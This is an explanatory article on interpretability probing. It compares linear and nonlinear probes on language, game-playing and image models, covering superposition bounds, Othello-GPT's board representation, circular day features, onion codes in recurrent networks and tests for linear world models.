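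| Features present | Is feature 1 present? | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1.00 |
| 1 and 2 | yes | 1.31 |
| 1 and 3 | yes | 0.19 |
| 2 | no | 0.31 |
| 3 | no | −0.81 |
| 2 and 5 | no | 0.62 |

If at most one feature is present, a threshold of 0.5 always gives the right answer. When two are present, no threshold works, because features 2 and 5 together give a higher reading than features 1 and 3, even though only the second pair includes feature 1.

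Different weights would not help. The vector for features 1 and 3 is (0.19, 0.59), and the vector for features 1 and 4 is (0.19, −0.59), so their midpoint is (0.19, 0). Feature 1 alone gives (1, 0). The "no" vector, for features 2 and 5, is (0.62, 0), which lies between that midpoint and (1, 0). Any flat boundary with all three "yes" vectors on one side therefore has the "no" vector on that side too.

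A nonlinear probe can still detect feature 1. The sixteen ways to have at most two of the five features present produce sixteen different vectors, so the probe only has to learn which of these vectors include feature 1. Every feature has its own direction, as the linear representation hypothesis requires, yet no linear probe can reliably detect feature 1. If features could also have intermediate values, even a nonlinear probe would fail, because feature 1 at a value of about 0.62 produces the same vector as features 2 and 5 together.

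### How many dimensions linear decoding needs

With more than two activations, the overlaps can be smaller. Garg and colleagues calculated how many activations d a layer needs to store m features when at most k are present at once. They allow a feature's probe to have weights that differ from the feature's direction. For example, suppose the direction for "cat" is (1, 0) and the direction for "happy" is (0.6, 0.8). These overlap, but a "cat" probe with weights (1, −0.75) outputs 1 for "cat" and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for "happy". A successful probe's weights therefore may not match the direction in which the network stores the feature.

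In general, the probe bᵢ for feature i reads

bᵢ·h = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ), summed over the other features j

The second term, the interference, stays below ε with k features present if each overlap bᵢ·aⱼ is below ε/k. Random directions achieve this once d is roughly k² log m / ε². A layer can therefore store exponentially many features and still allow linear decoding.

Garg and colleagues also proved that no cleverer arrangement can do much better. If d is too small, any sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interferes. There are then so many such pairs that at least one probe must pick up interference from 2k other features. At least k of these push its reading in the same direction, and an input with those k features gives a wrong reading. Up to constant factors, for a fixed ε, the requirements are:

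| Decoder | Enough activations | Necessary activations |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | k log(m/k) | (not part of their result) |
| Linear | k² log m | (k² / log k) log(m/k) |

The nonlinear result comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal with few nonzero parts from a small number of measurements. The linear requirement grows almost as fast as the square of k. Adding a threshold or a ReLU to each linear probe doesn't change this, because neither alters the order of the readings.

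Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, give an example with a million features, of which 100 are present at once. According to the formulas, nonlinear decoding needs about 920 activations and linear decoding needs about 20,000. A typical transformer has 4,096, so they conclude that it has enough for nonlinear decoding but far too few for linear decoding. With 200 features present, the requirements rise to about 1,700 and 64,000.

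These figures set the unknown constants in the formulas to 1, so they indicate a trend, not actual limits. The bounds also require a probe to work for every possible combination of features. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√4096 = 0.016. With 100 features present, positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel, and the total interference is typically about √100 × 0.016 = 0.16. A threshold of 0.7 would then detect a feature in about 97 percent of the inputs that have it and give a false alarm in about four of every million that don't. Linear probes could therefore work very well on random combinations even in a layer where they fail on the worst ones.

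Related real features tend to appear together rather than at random, so the interference may not cancel as well. Garg and colleagues also point out that the bounds don't settle what a two-layer decoder could do. The MLP step in a transformer is such a decoder, and it might recover features in superposition that none of its neurons could detect alone.

### Linear probes on new combinations

A linear probe can fit the feature combinations in its training data and then fail on others. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this with artificial vectors, for which they knew the true features and directions. In their smallest example, three features share two activations. The training data pair feature 2 with feature 1 and with feature 3, but features 1 and 3 appear together only in the test data. Probes for features 1 and 3 did well on the familiar pairs and failed on the new one. The probe for feature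 2 was inaccurate even on the familiar pairs.

They compared linear probes with sparse coding, a nonlinear method that has two parts. It first learns a list of directions from many activation vectors. For each new vector h, it then searches for feature values z that minimise

½‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The columns of W are the learned directions. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction of h, and the second penalises large feature values, which drives most of them to zero. A linear classifier then predicts the label from z, so the nonlinear part of the decoding is the search for z.

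With up to 500 features, sparse coding was right on 92 percent of the new combinations and the linear probe on 83 percent. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues supplied the true directions instead of learned ones, accuracy was about 97 percent even with 10,000 features, so the information was available at every size. But the true directions of a real network are not known, and with thousands of features the learned directions were so poor that sparse coding did worse than the linear probe. Sparse autoencoders, which replace sparse coding's search with a single pass through a trained network, gave no consistent advantage over linear probes on the original vectors.

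The differences were much smaller on real language models. Across eight text-classification datasets, such as news topics and product reviews, the average accuracies were:

| Model | Linear probe | Sparse autoencoder | Sparse coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.21 | 92.21 | 92.38 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.62 | 94.63 | 95.79 |

Sparse coding gained less than 0.2 points over the linear probe on either model. But the training and test texts contained the same kinds of combinations, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues knew of no public benchmark that withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text. We therefore still don't know how often superposition makes linear probes fail on real models. When a probe fails on unfamiliar combinations, the network may still have stored the feature as a direction, but with too much interference for a weighted sum to remove.

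## Where have linear and nonlinear probes disagreed, and what explained it?

The best-known disagreement between linear and nonlinear probes is over Othello-GPT, a transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. In 2022, MLP probes could read the board state from its activations almost without error, but linear probes could not. A year later, other researchers changed the labels the probes were trained to predict, and linear probes succeeded on the same network.

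### How Othello-GPT learned the game

Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Black moves first. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour, so a single move can affect squares far from the new disc.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer with 512 activations per token only to predict the next move in Othello games. Its input was a list of moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares where players can place a disc, and it received no rules or board. Before training, its top prediction was an illegal move 93.29 percent of the time. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, this fell to 0.01 percent. Li and colleagues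 also chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The error rate was still only 0.02 percent, so the network wasn't just repeating games it had memorised.

Since the legal moves depend on the current board, the network might keep track of the board internally. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47 percent of the time. These are the probes' error rates in percent:

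| Layer | Untrained, linear | Trained, linear | Untrained, MLP | Trained, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 4.6 |

At layer 7, the linear probe gets more than 20% of the squares wrong, and the MLP less than 2%. On the untrained network, the MLP improves on the linear probe by at most 2.5 percentage points. This baseline shows that the MLP could not work out the board from a random mixture of moves, so training must have put something useful into the activations. Liu and colleagues had no such baseline for their MLP on ELMo. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was nonlinear "in an essential way".

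### Changing the board inside the network

Li and colleagues then tested whether the network uses what the MLP had found. They chose a square and adjusted the activation vector x until the probe reported a different colour there:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

L is the probe's cross-entropy loss for the board they wanted, and α sets the size of each step. They repeated the change at each layer from the fourth onward, because later layers would otherwise bring back information about the old board.

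For an edited board with N legal moves, the error count was the number of legal moves missing from the network's N most probable moves plus the number of illegal moves among them. The average was 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. On boards that no legal game can produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The network therefore uses the information that the MLP probe decoded.

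### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept Li and colleagues' network and changed the labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The numbers are accuracies in percent:

| Layer | Linear: black, white, empty | MLP: black, white, empty | Linear: mine, yours, empty |
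|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

With the new labels, the linear probe does better than the MLP did with the old ones. Nanda and colleagues also report 90.9 percent accuracy for it at layer 0, before the network has processed any earlier moves. That is implausible, since they could tell empty squares from occupied ones at that layer only 76.8 percent of the time. The last column may therefore be off by one layer relative to the others, but the linear probe would still be more accurate if we shifted the column to match. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same accuracies for the new labels, from 90.8 percent at the first layer to 99.5 percent at the last.

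A black disc is "mine" when Black is to move and "yours" when White is. For an occupied square, colour is therefore the XOR of owner and turn, which a linear probe can't compute even if it can decode both. It can still recognise empty squares, and a probe that got all of those right and guessed the colour of the others would score about 76 percent, close to the 75 percent that Nanda and colleagues measured.

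The new labels also suit the rules better. A move is legal if it traps the opponent's discs, whichever colour those are, so a network that stores whether each disc belongs to the current player or the opponent can apply the same rule for both players. Nanda and colleagues found some attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's.

They could also edit the board more simply than Li and colleagues, by adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations. This left 0.10 errors per board, compared with 0.12 for the MLP method. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left 0.02, compared with 0.11. Late in the game, the network often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probe decodes the whole board correctly, so it may also use shortcuts that don't require the full board. Editing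 the board at that stage still changed the network's predictions, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the edit.

### What had the MLP probe found?

There are two compatible readings of the MLP probe's success. One is that the probe found a real representation of the board but described it by colour, when the network represented each disc by its owner. The network did track the board, and the probe's success was the first evidence of where and how well. The other reading is that the probe computed colour itself, as the XOR of two linear features, owner and turn. It probably did, but only because the network had learned a feature for the owner of each disc.

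Li and colleagues' controls could not have shown whether the network stored each disc's colour or its owner. An untrained network has no owner feature for the MLP to combine with the turn, so the baseline would be poor in either case. The intervention can't distinguish the two either, because the turn is fixed within a single position, so changing a disc from white to black is the same edit as changing its owner. A more informative test would change only the network's record of whose turn it is. Its predictions should then switch to the other player's legal moves if it stored colours, but stay the same if it stored owners and used only those to choose moves.

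Nanda and colleagues describe the original labels as a case of "projecting our preconceptions" onto the network. They give another example of a neuron whose activation is the squared distance between two objects. One could say that the neuron represents distance nonlinearly, or that it linearly represents squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law of gravity. A gap between a linear probe and an MLP may therefore depend as much on the experimenter's choice of label as on the network.

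### Days of the week in a circle

Some features don't fit on a single line. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped similar directions that sparse autoencoders had learned from GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. One group arranged the days of the week in order around a circle, and another did the same for the months. If we number the days from 0 to 6, an ideal circle puts day α at

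(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

A linear probe can still identify each day. The seven points are the corners of a heptagon, and a straight line can cut off any one corner. In the plane of the circle, though, no straight line separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days, because they aren't next to one another. An MLP could learn that grouping easily. (A linear probe on the whole activation vector might also manage it by using other dimensions.)

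To rule out a simpler description, Engels and colleagues defined a multidimensional feature as reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be independent, and breeds of dog might never occur together. A circle meets neither condition, because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, and both coordinates are usually nonzero. Real features satisfy such definitions only approximately, so Engels and colleagues scored 1,000 groups from GPT-2 on both tests, and the days of the week ranked ninth.

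Engels and colleagues also tested whether the circle affects answers to questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers moved the vector to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the vector to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector.

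Engels and colleagues found the circle for this experiment with a linear probe whose two outputs were the cosine and sine. So changing the label helps here too, provided the new label has two numbers. They accept that the circle is linear in the sense that it lies in a small linear subspace. The evidence rules out a representation along a single direction, which would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends.

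It is less clear whether the positions between the days mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's vector towards Sunday, as one would expect if the circle represented time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved the vector by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of about the same size.

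Gupta and colleagues also had the model continue sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the vector for "Wednesday" halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. Small changes to the vector also had less effect near the seven days than between them. They concluded that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. They added that the tokens for the names of days partly explain the pattern in the effects of small changes, and that a concept with continuous values, such as colour, might behave differently.

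If seven labels describe the feature completely and a linear probe can read them all, the continuous ring comes from the curve that researchers drew through the seven points.

### Onion codes in small recurrent networks

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code that is harder to redescribe. They trained gated recurrent networks (GRUs), which, like LSTMs, read one token at a time, to repeat up to nine random symbols. When the input ends, the network's activation vector has to contain every symbol and its position.

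The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 activations, give a symbol the same direction wherever it occurs and use the length of the vector to mark its position. The vector is roughly

h = s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + s₃e₃ + …

Here eⱼ is the vector for the symbol in position j, and the scales sⱼ differ greatly. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to remove one layer to read the next.

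A version with one activation shows why a linear probe fails. Let A be +1 and B be −1, and let the scales be 1 for the first symbol and 0.1 for the second:

| Sequence | h | First symbol | Second symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| BB | −1.1 | B | B |
| BA | −0.9 | B | A |
| AB | 0.9 | A | B |
| AA | 1.1 | A | A |

The sign of h gives the first symbol. The second symbol alternates as h increases, so no single threshold can identify it, but subtracting the first symbol's contribution leaves a remainder whose sign gives the second. The GRU similarly outputs the symbol with the largest scale, receives that symbol as its next input and removes it from the vector.

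In experiments by Csordás and colleagues on networks with 64 activations, linear and MLP probes both failed to predict the whole sequence at once. A probe designed to extract one symbol at a time was 98 percent accurate. A large enough MLP could in principle carry out all the steps, but the one they trained did not learn to. A feature can therefore be present even when both a linear probe and an MLP probe fail to find it.

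To look for a linear description, Csordás and colleagues searched for a separate subspace for each position. They then replaced the contents of some of these subspaces with those from another sequence, and checked whether the network repeated the intended mixture. They also tried the same search with pairs of neighbouring symbols as the labels. In the onion intervention, they instead added the difference between a new symbol's vector and the old one's, at a scale learned for that position. The table gives the share of sequences that came out as intended:

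| Intervention | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, single symbols | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Linear, pairs of symbols | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The columns show the number of activations. For the network with 256 activations, relabelling works much as it did for Othello. The code looks nonlinear when the labels are single symbols and linear when they are pairs. Neither label works for the two smallest networks. The search did not cause this failure, because it succeeded on small networks that didn't receive their own outputs as inputs.

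The onion intervention also works on the largest networks, which have linear codes, so on its own it would be weaker evidence that the small networks use onion codes. Csordás and colleagues also looked at the GRU's gates, which control how much of each input enters the vector. In a network with 64 activations, all the gates closed gradually together, which gives each position its own scale. In a network with 1,024 activations, different gates closed sharply at different positions, which gives each position its own subspace. The small networks could still have some other linear description, and Csordás and colleagues did not test whether transformers learn onion codes.

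### Two features on one axis

The designers of a 2026 puzzle for people learning AI safety research planted a nonlinear feature in a small text classifier. The classifier has eight yes-or-no outputs, including whether a text mentions food and whether it mentions a country. In a hidden layer of 64 activations, linear probes detected seven of the eight properties almost perfectly. For "country", the linear probe was no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.487, while an MLP probe scored 0.987. (AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example.)

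The network stores food and country on the same axis. The sign of a vector's position on this axis indicates food, and a position near zero indicates a country. The squared position alone predicts "country" with an AUC of 0.976. In an idealised version, the four cases lie along the axis in this order:

| Position | Food? | Country? |
|---|---|---|
| Far below zero | no | no |
| Just below zero | no | yes |
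| Just above zero | yes | yes |
| Far above zero | yes | no |

One threshold can separate the two "yes" cases for food from the "no" cases, but the "yes" cases for country are in the middle, so a probe needs two thresholds or a squared term to pick them out.

Unlike colour in Othello, "country" was not a simple combination of the other labels. One person who solved the puzzle tested AND, OR and XOR on every pair of the other seven properties, and none matched "country" in more than 51.2 percent of texts. Some linear relabelling is still possible. In the idealised version, a single threshold can detect "food but no country", and another can detect "food or country". But these are odd labels. One reason to prefer the original is that "country" is one of the classifier's eight outputs, so later layers have to recover it, whereas Othello-GPT never had to output a colour.

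### Probes that measure distances between words

Between linear probes and MLPs are probes that allow only one kind of nonlinearity. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, designed one to find whole grammatical trees. In the tree for "the dogs run", neighbouring words are one step apart and "the" is two steps from "run". The probe learns a matrix B such that the number of steps between words i and j is approximately

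‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

B is a linear map, but the distance computed with it contains squares and products of activations. A linear score on the two vectors would be the sum of one number computed from each word's vector, so it could not measure whether the vectors are close.

Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because this worked better in practice, and the example suggests why. If the step from "the" to "dogs" and the step from "dogs" to "run" are perpendicular and have length 1, the squared distance between "the" and "run" is 1 + 1 = 2 by the Pythagorean theorem, which matches their distance in the tree. The unsquared distance would be 1.41.

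To turn the distances into a tree, they joined each sentence's words by the connections with the smallest total distance. The table gives the percentage of correct connections:

| Vectors | Correct connections |
|---|---|
| None (each word joined to the next) | 48.9 |
| ELMo layer 0 | 26.8 |
| ELMo layer 0 with an untrained LSTM layer | 59.8 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 77.0 |
| BERT-large layer 15 | 82.5 |

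The untrained layer does better than linking each word to its neighbour, and ELMo's trained layer scores another 17 points higher. Hewitt and Manning also found that mapping the vectors to more than 64 or 128 dimensions didn't improve the results, so the information fits into a small part of the space. They expected a deep network to produce more accurate trees from the same vectors, but they wanted to test the narrower claim that a single measure of distance works for all pairs of words.

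In *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021), White and colleagues questioned the linear map B, since nothing guarantees that BERT stores syntax in a form that a linear map can use. They thought it unfair to compare a small linear probe with a neural network that has many more parameters, so they used a kernel instead. A kernel compares two vectors as if it had first expanded each one into a longer list of nonlinear combinations of its entries, without computing that list. This made the probe nonlinear without a larger model. *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More* (2024) proposed a simpler version.

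If a nonlinear probe that uses a kernel scores higher than a linear probe, the reason can't be that it has more weights, but it may still be computing something new.

### Where the two kinds of probe agree

For many properties, a linear probe is enough. According to Engels and colleagues, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) and Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found latitude, longitude and years of birth and death along single directions in language models.

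Recent comparisons also show few large gaps. *PoolBench* (2026) compares linear and MLP probes on a range of concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Both probes are almost perfect on the easy concepts and little better than chance on the hard ones. *PoolBench* concludes that a more expressive probe would not detect the hard concepts either. That is plausible for probes of similar size, but the onion codes show that an MLP can fail to read information that a different kind of probe can.

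On medical questions, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that MLP probes were no better than linear probes at classifying a model's failures into three types. A kernel probe was slightly better than a linear one at predicting whether an answer was correct (AUC 0.734 versus 0.720).

In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, Garg and Shani (2026) used an MLP to test whether a linear probe had failed because the information was encoded nonlinearly. They studied CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and changed one spatial word in a caption, such as "on" to "beneath". A linear probe on the vector for the whole caption identified the new word with accuracy only 0.066 above chance. An MLP raised this to 0.086, while a linear probe on simple word counts reached 0.359. The word could be identified almost perfectly from its own vectors. A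 simple nonlinear code is therefore unlikely to explain the linear probe's failure, and Garg and Shani infer that CLIP loses the spatial relation when it combines the caption into one vector.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found a few real disagreements between linear and nonlinear probes among 72 combinations of model and task. In 61 of them, the model's own output step could decode the answer from an earlier layer, and a slightly adjusted version succeeded in one more. Five required an MLP probe, and every method failed in the other five. The MLP appeared to succeed at naming the colour of an object, but in all six models it did no better than on a control task. The correct answer was among its ten most probable ones in 82 to 88 percent of cases on the real task and 88 to 99 percent on the control task.

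## Can a linear probe succeed when the model does not represent the feature linearly?

A linear probe can succeed on a feature that has no direction of its own in the network, because it only needs a weighted sum of the activations that correlates with the label. That sum may combine several simpler features or track another property that accompanies the label. If the activation vector is a rich enough nonlinear function of the input, weighted sums can match almost any smooth property, even in a network with random weights.

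### Adding up simpler features

The red triangle that Gurnee and colleagues used as a warning shows how composition works. Let r be 1 for red shapes and 0 for others, and let t be 1 for triangles and 0 for others. The network stores them along two perpendicular directions of length 1, so its activation vector is h = r·u + t·v. A probe with the weights u + v computes r + t:

| Shape | r + t | Above 1.5? |
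|---|---|---|
| Blue circle | 0 | no |
| Red circle | 1 | no |
| Blue triangle | 1 | no |
| Red triangle | 2 | yes |

The probe makes no mistakes, although h has no term for red triangles. With a threshold of 0.5, the same sum detects shapes that are red or triangular. A network with 1,000 such features has 499,500 pairs of features, and a linear probe could detect each pair.

Another network might compute the combination itself. A neuron that outputs ReLU(r + t − 1) is active only for red triangles, and the network could store the result along a third direction w. A probe would succeed on both networks, but their average vectors for the four combinations of color and shape would differ. Adding the averages for red triangles and blue circles, then subtracting those for red circles and blue triangles, gives zero in the first network and w in the second.

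Gurnee and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in real models, where separate neurons respond to different types of athlete. A probe for "athlete" could add up these neurons' activations. The researchers could recognise this case because only one of the neurons responds to each athlete, but this check doesn't work for combinations like the red triangle, whose parts occur together.

This arithmetic assumes features are either on or off. A commenter on Sam Marks's post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (2024) gave a counterexample with two features x and y that take all values between 0 and 1 equally often and count as present above 0.5. The cases with both present fill one quarter of a square, and no straight line cuts off exactly that quarter. The best line of the form x + y = c has c = 4/3 and misclassifies about 8 percent of cases.

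### Reading a property that accompanies the label

A probe can also succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with the label. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. It may detect political content in general if the training data contain only people's names, or people in general if the data contain politicians' names and random words. Either probe could score well on test data from the same source.

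Their own probe for false statements may be an example. It reached 90 percent accuracy with access to 1,024 neurons, but they suspect that it detected the model's response to an unexpected completion. Most false completions are also surprising, so they could not use the data to distinguish falsehood from surprise.

If a neuron also responds to a second feature that is rare in the test data, that response is easy to miss. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of its other activations were on section headings, which are so rare among random words that they hardly affected the score.

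Control tasks don't detect when a probe relies on surprise instead of falsehood, because either kind of probe would do equally badly on random word labels. Comparing the network with an untrained one doesn't help either if the network learned to represent surprise during training. The remedy is to choose data in which surprise and falsehood don't coincide, such as surprising truths and plausible falsehoods.

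A probe trained on statements about cities can appear to detect truth when it only detects whether the city and country match. A statement like "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand" is true exactly when they match, but a negated statement like "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela" is true exactly when they don't. A probe that learned to detect matches from the first kind of statement would fail on the second. Marks found that a probe for truth transferred poorly from statements without "not" to statements with it, which fits this explanation. The probe transferred well between statements that began with "Alice:" and statements that began with "Bob:".

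### XORs with no obvious use

A linear probe cannot compute the XOR of two on-or-off features by composing them, because no weighted sum of the two matches it. If the probe succeeds, a nonlinear step must have come before it. Rohin Shah, who had worked on a Google DeepMind paper about probing, suggested that language models make XORs linearly decodable even when the models have no obvious use for them. Marks thought this was "absolutely bonkers" and ran experiments to disprove it.

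Marks put "Alice:" in front of half of the statements about cities and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He then trained linear probes on Llama-2-13B's layer-14 vector for the final full stop. The probes detected almost perfectly whether a statement had exactly one of two features, beginning with "Alice" or containing "not". Computing this has no obvious use for the model. Marks got similar results in every other case he tried, including random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

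Linear probes can detect the XOR of two features partly because of the model's training. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, linear probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" but did no better than 75 percent on their XOR, which is the best a linear rule can do from the two features alone. The effect may also vary between models. A commenter using a different model combined the names with the sentiment of Amazon reviews and reported over 90 percent accuracy on each feature but at most 75 percent on the XOR.

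A linear probe can decode a XOR b even if the model doesn't compute XOR for its own sake. Since a XOR b equals a + b − 2ab, the vector only needs to contain a trace of the product ab along some other direction. Marks leaned towards thinking that many useful features correlate slightly with such combinations, and that the probe adds up their weak signals. A commenter suggested that the model computes feature a slightly differently when feature b is present, perhaps because the same attention heads contribute to both.

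If XORs had directions as strong as those of ordinary features, linear probes should generalize very badly. Suppose we train a probe for a on data in which b is always absent. In that data, a and a XOR b are the same, so a probe can fit it using either or both. If the network stores each as +1 or −1 along its own direction, a probe that weights both equally gives a score of +2 or −2 in training. When b is present, the XOR changes sign and the two cancel, so the score is always zero.

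Real probes usually do better, probably because XOR directions are weaker. If the XOR is stored at half strength, the trained probe also gives it half the weight, so it contributes only a quarter as much as a does. The score is ±1.25 in training and ±0.75 once b is present, which is smaller but still has the correct sign. In Marks's data, "not" and "Alice" lay along the first and third directions of greatest variation, while their XOR was visible only from the sixth onward.

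*Compressed Computation* (2025) found a similar difference in a toy network. Reading one input from the network's neurons takes a weight vector of length 6.8, while reading the XOR of two inputs takes one of length 16.3. A penalty on squared weights is therefore nearly six times as large for the XOR, so a probe trained with such a penalty will tend to learn the input rather than the XOR.

### Why random features are enough

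Random networks can also make nonlinear properties of their input linearly decodable. For example, a network might pass an input x between 0 and 1 through 100 ReLU units with random weights and biases, so that each unit's output bends at a random value of x. Plotted against x, a weighted sum of these outputs is a line that can bend in 100 places. Training a linear probe can find weights that make this line closely follow x², or a wave with a few peaks, even though the network itself was never trained.

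Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, state a general version of this result. If a property is a smooth enough function of the input, it equals a weighted average over infinitely many random units. A finite number of units approximates that average, much as a poll approximates the opinion of a population. To decode k properties with a total squared error of at most ε, except with probability δ, it is enough to have

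d ≥ kK²R² / (εδ)

random units. K limits the size of a unit's output, and R measures how complicated the properties are. Twice as many units therefore allow half the error. The theorem guarantees success only when d is large enough, so whether it explains a probe's success on a real network of 768 or 5,120 activations is an empirical question. In Marks's shuffled model, for example, 5,120 activations were not enough for XOR.

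### A stricter definition and three tests

Kutluozen and colleagues contrast such a network with what they call a linear world model. They consider images generated from known factors, such as the positions of objects. Let z̃ be the factors after rescaling, so that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The network f is a linear world model of these factors if

f(x) = W z̃(x) + μ + ε(x), with the average of ‖ε(x)‖² at most σ²‖W‖²

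Here W gives each factor a direction, μ is a constant, and ε is the remainder, which must be uncorrelated with the factors. ‖W‖² is the variance in the activations due to the factors, so a small σ² means the factors account for most of the variance.

An ordinary linear probe predicts the factors from the activations, and its forward R² is the share of the factors' variance it explains. Kutluozen and colleagues propose three more tests.

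**Reverse predictivity** turns the probe around. It predicts the activations from the factors with a linear map:

reverse R² = 1 − (average of ‖f(x) − W′z(x) − μ′‖²) / (total variance of f)

W′ and μ′ are the best-fitting weights and constants. Twelve factors can explain at most the variance along the twelve directions in which the activations vary most. Dividing the variance the factors explain by this maximum gives the share of the attainable variance they explain.

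**Spectral concentration** rescales those leading directions to equal variance and measures how much of each, on average, is a linear function of the factors.

**Transfer** trains a probe under one condition, such as one drawing style, and tests it under another.

High scores don't prove that a network has a linear world model, though low scores are evidence against one. The definition is also much stricter than the linear representation hypothesis, because a network can have a direction for every factor and still get a low reverse R². Suppose a network has 768 activations and stores 12 factors and 756 unrelated features, each along its own perpendicular direction and with equal variance. A linear probe can predict the factors perfectly from the activations, so the forward R² is 1. But the factors explain only 12/768 of the variance in the activations, so the reverse R² is 0.016.

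### Networks with equal probe scores

To check the tests, Kutluozen and colleagues drew two factors at random, converted them into 256 random cosine waves and passed these through a small ReLU network. With random weights, the network's forward R² was close to 1 by a width of about 100. Its reverse R² levelled off near 0.2. (A linear function of the two factors already explained 25 percent of the variance in the cosine waves, which may be part of the reason that it didn't fall further.)

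They also trained networks to output the factors through a linear layer. At a width of 1,024, the forward R² was 1.000 with or without weight decay, but the reverse R² was 0.9935 with weight decay and 0.7841 without it. A linear layer needs large weights to read a factor from a direction with little variance. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so it encourages the network to store the factors along directions with more variance. It discourages probes from reading XORs for the same reason.

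The tests separated random networks from trained ones less well at larger sizes. As the random networks grew wider, their transfer scores approached those of the trained networks, and their spectral concentration rose from 0.16 at a width of 4 to 0.71 at a width of 1,024.

### Results for a pretrained image model

Kutluozen and colleagues then tested Meta's image model DINOv3 on simple drawn scenes with four people and two animals. Each layout came in an underwater style and a Western style, and the factors were the objects' twelve position coordinates. They compared the model with a copy that had random weights:

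| Test | Pretrained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R² | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Forward R², tuned probe | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Share of attainable variance (underwater) | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation, other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

The correlations are between predicted and true positions, for probes on the average of the image's patch vectors. The other rows use the model's summary vector for the whole image.

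The random copy falls well short of the pretrained model on forward R², so richness alone doesn't explain the probe's success at this size. The difference is much larger on reverse R², about tenfold. Kutluozen and colleagues place DINOv3 between a random network and a linear world model. They consider transfer the strongest sign of learned structure, because the pretrained model kept its full advantage when the style changed.

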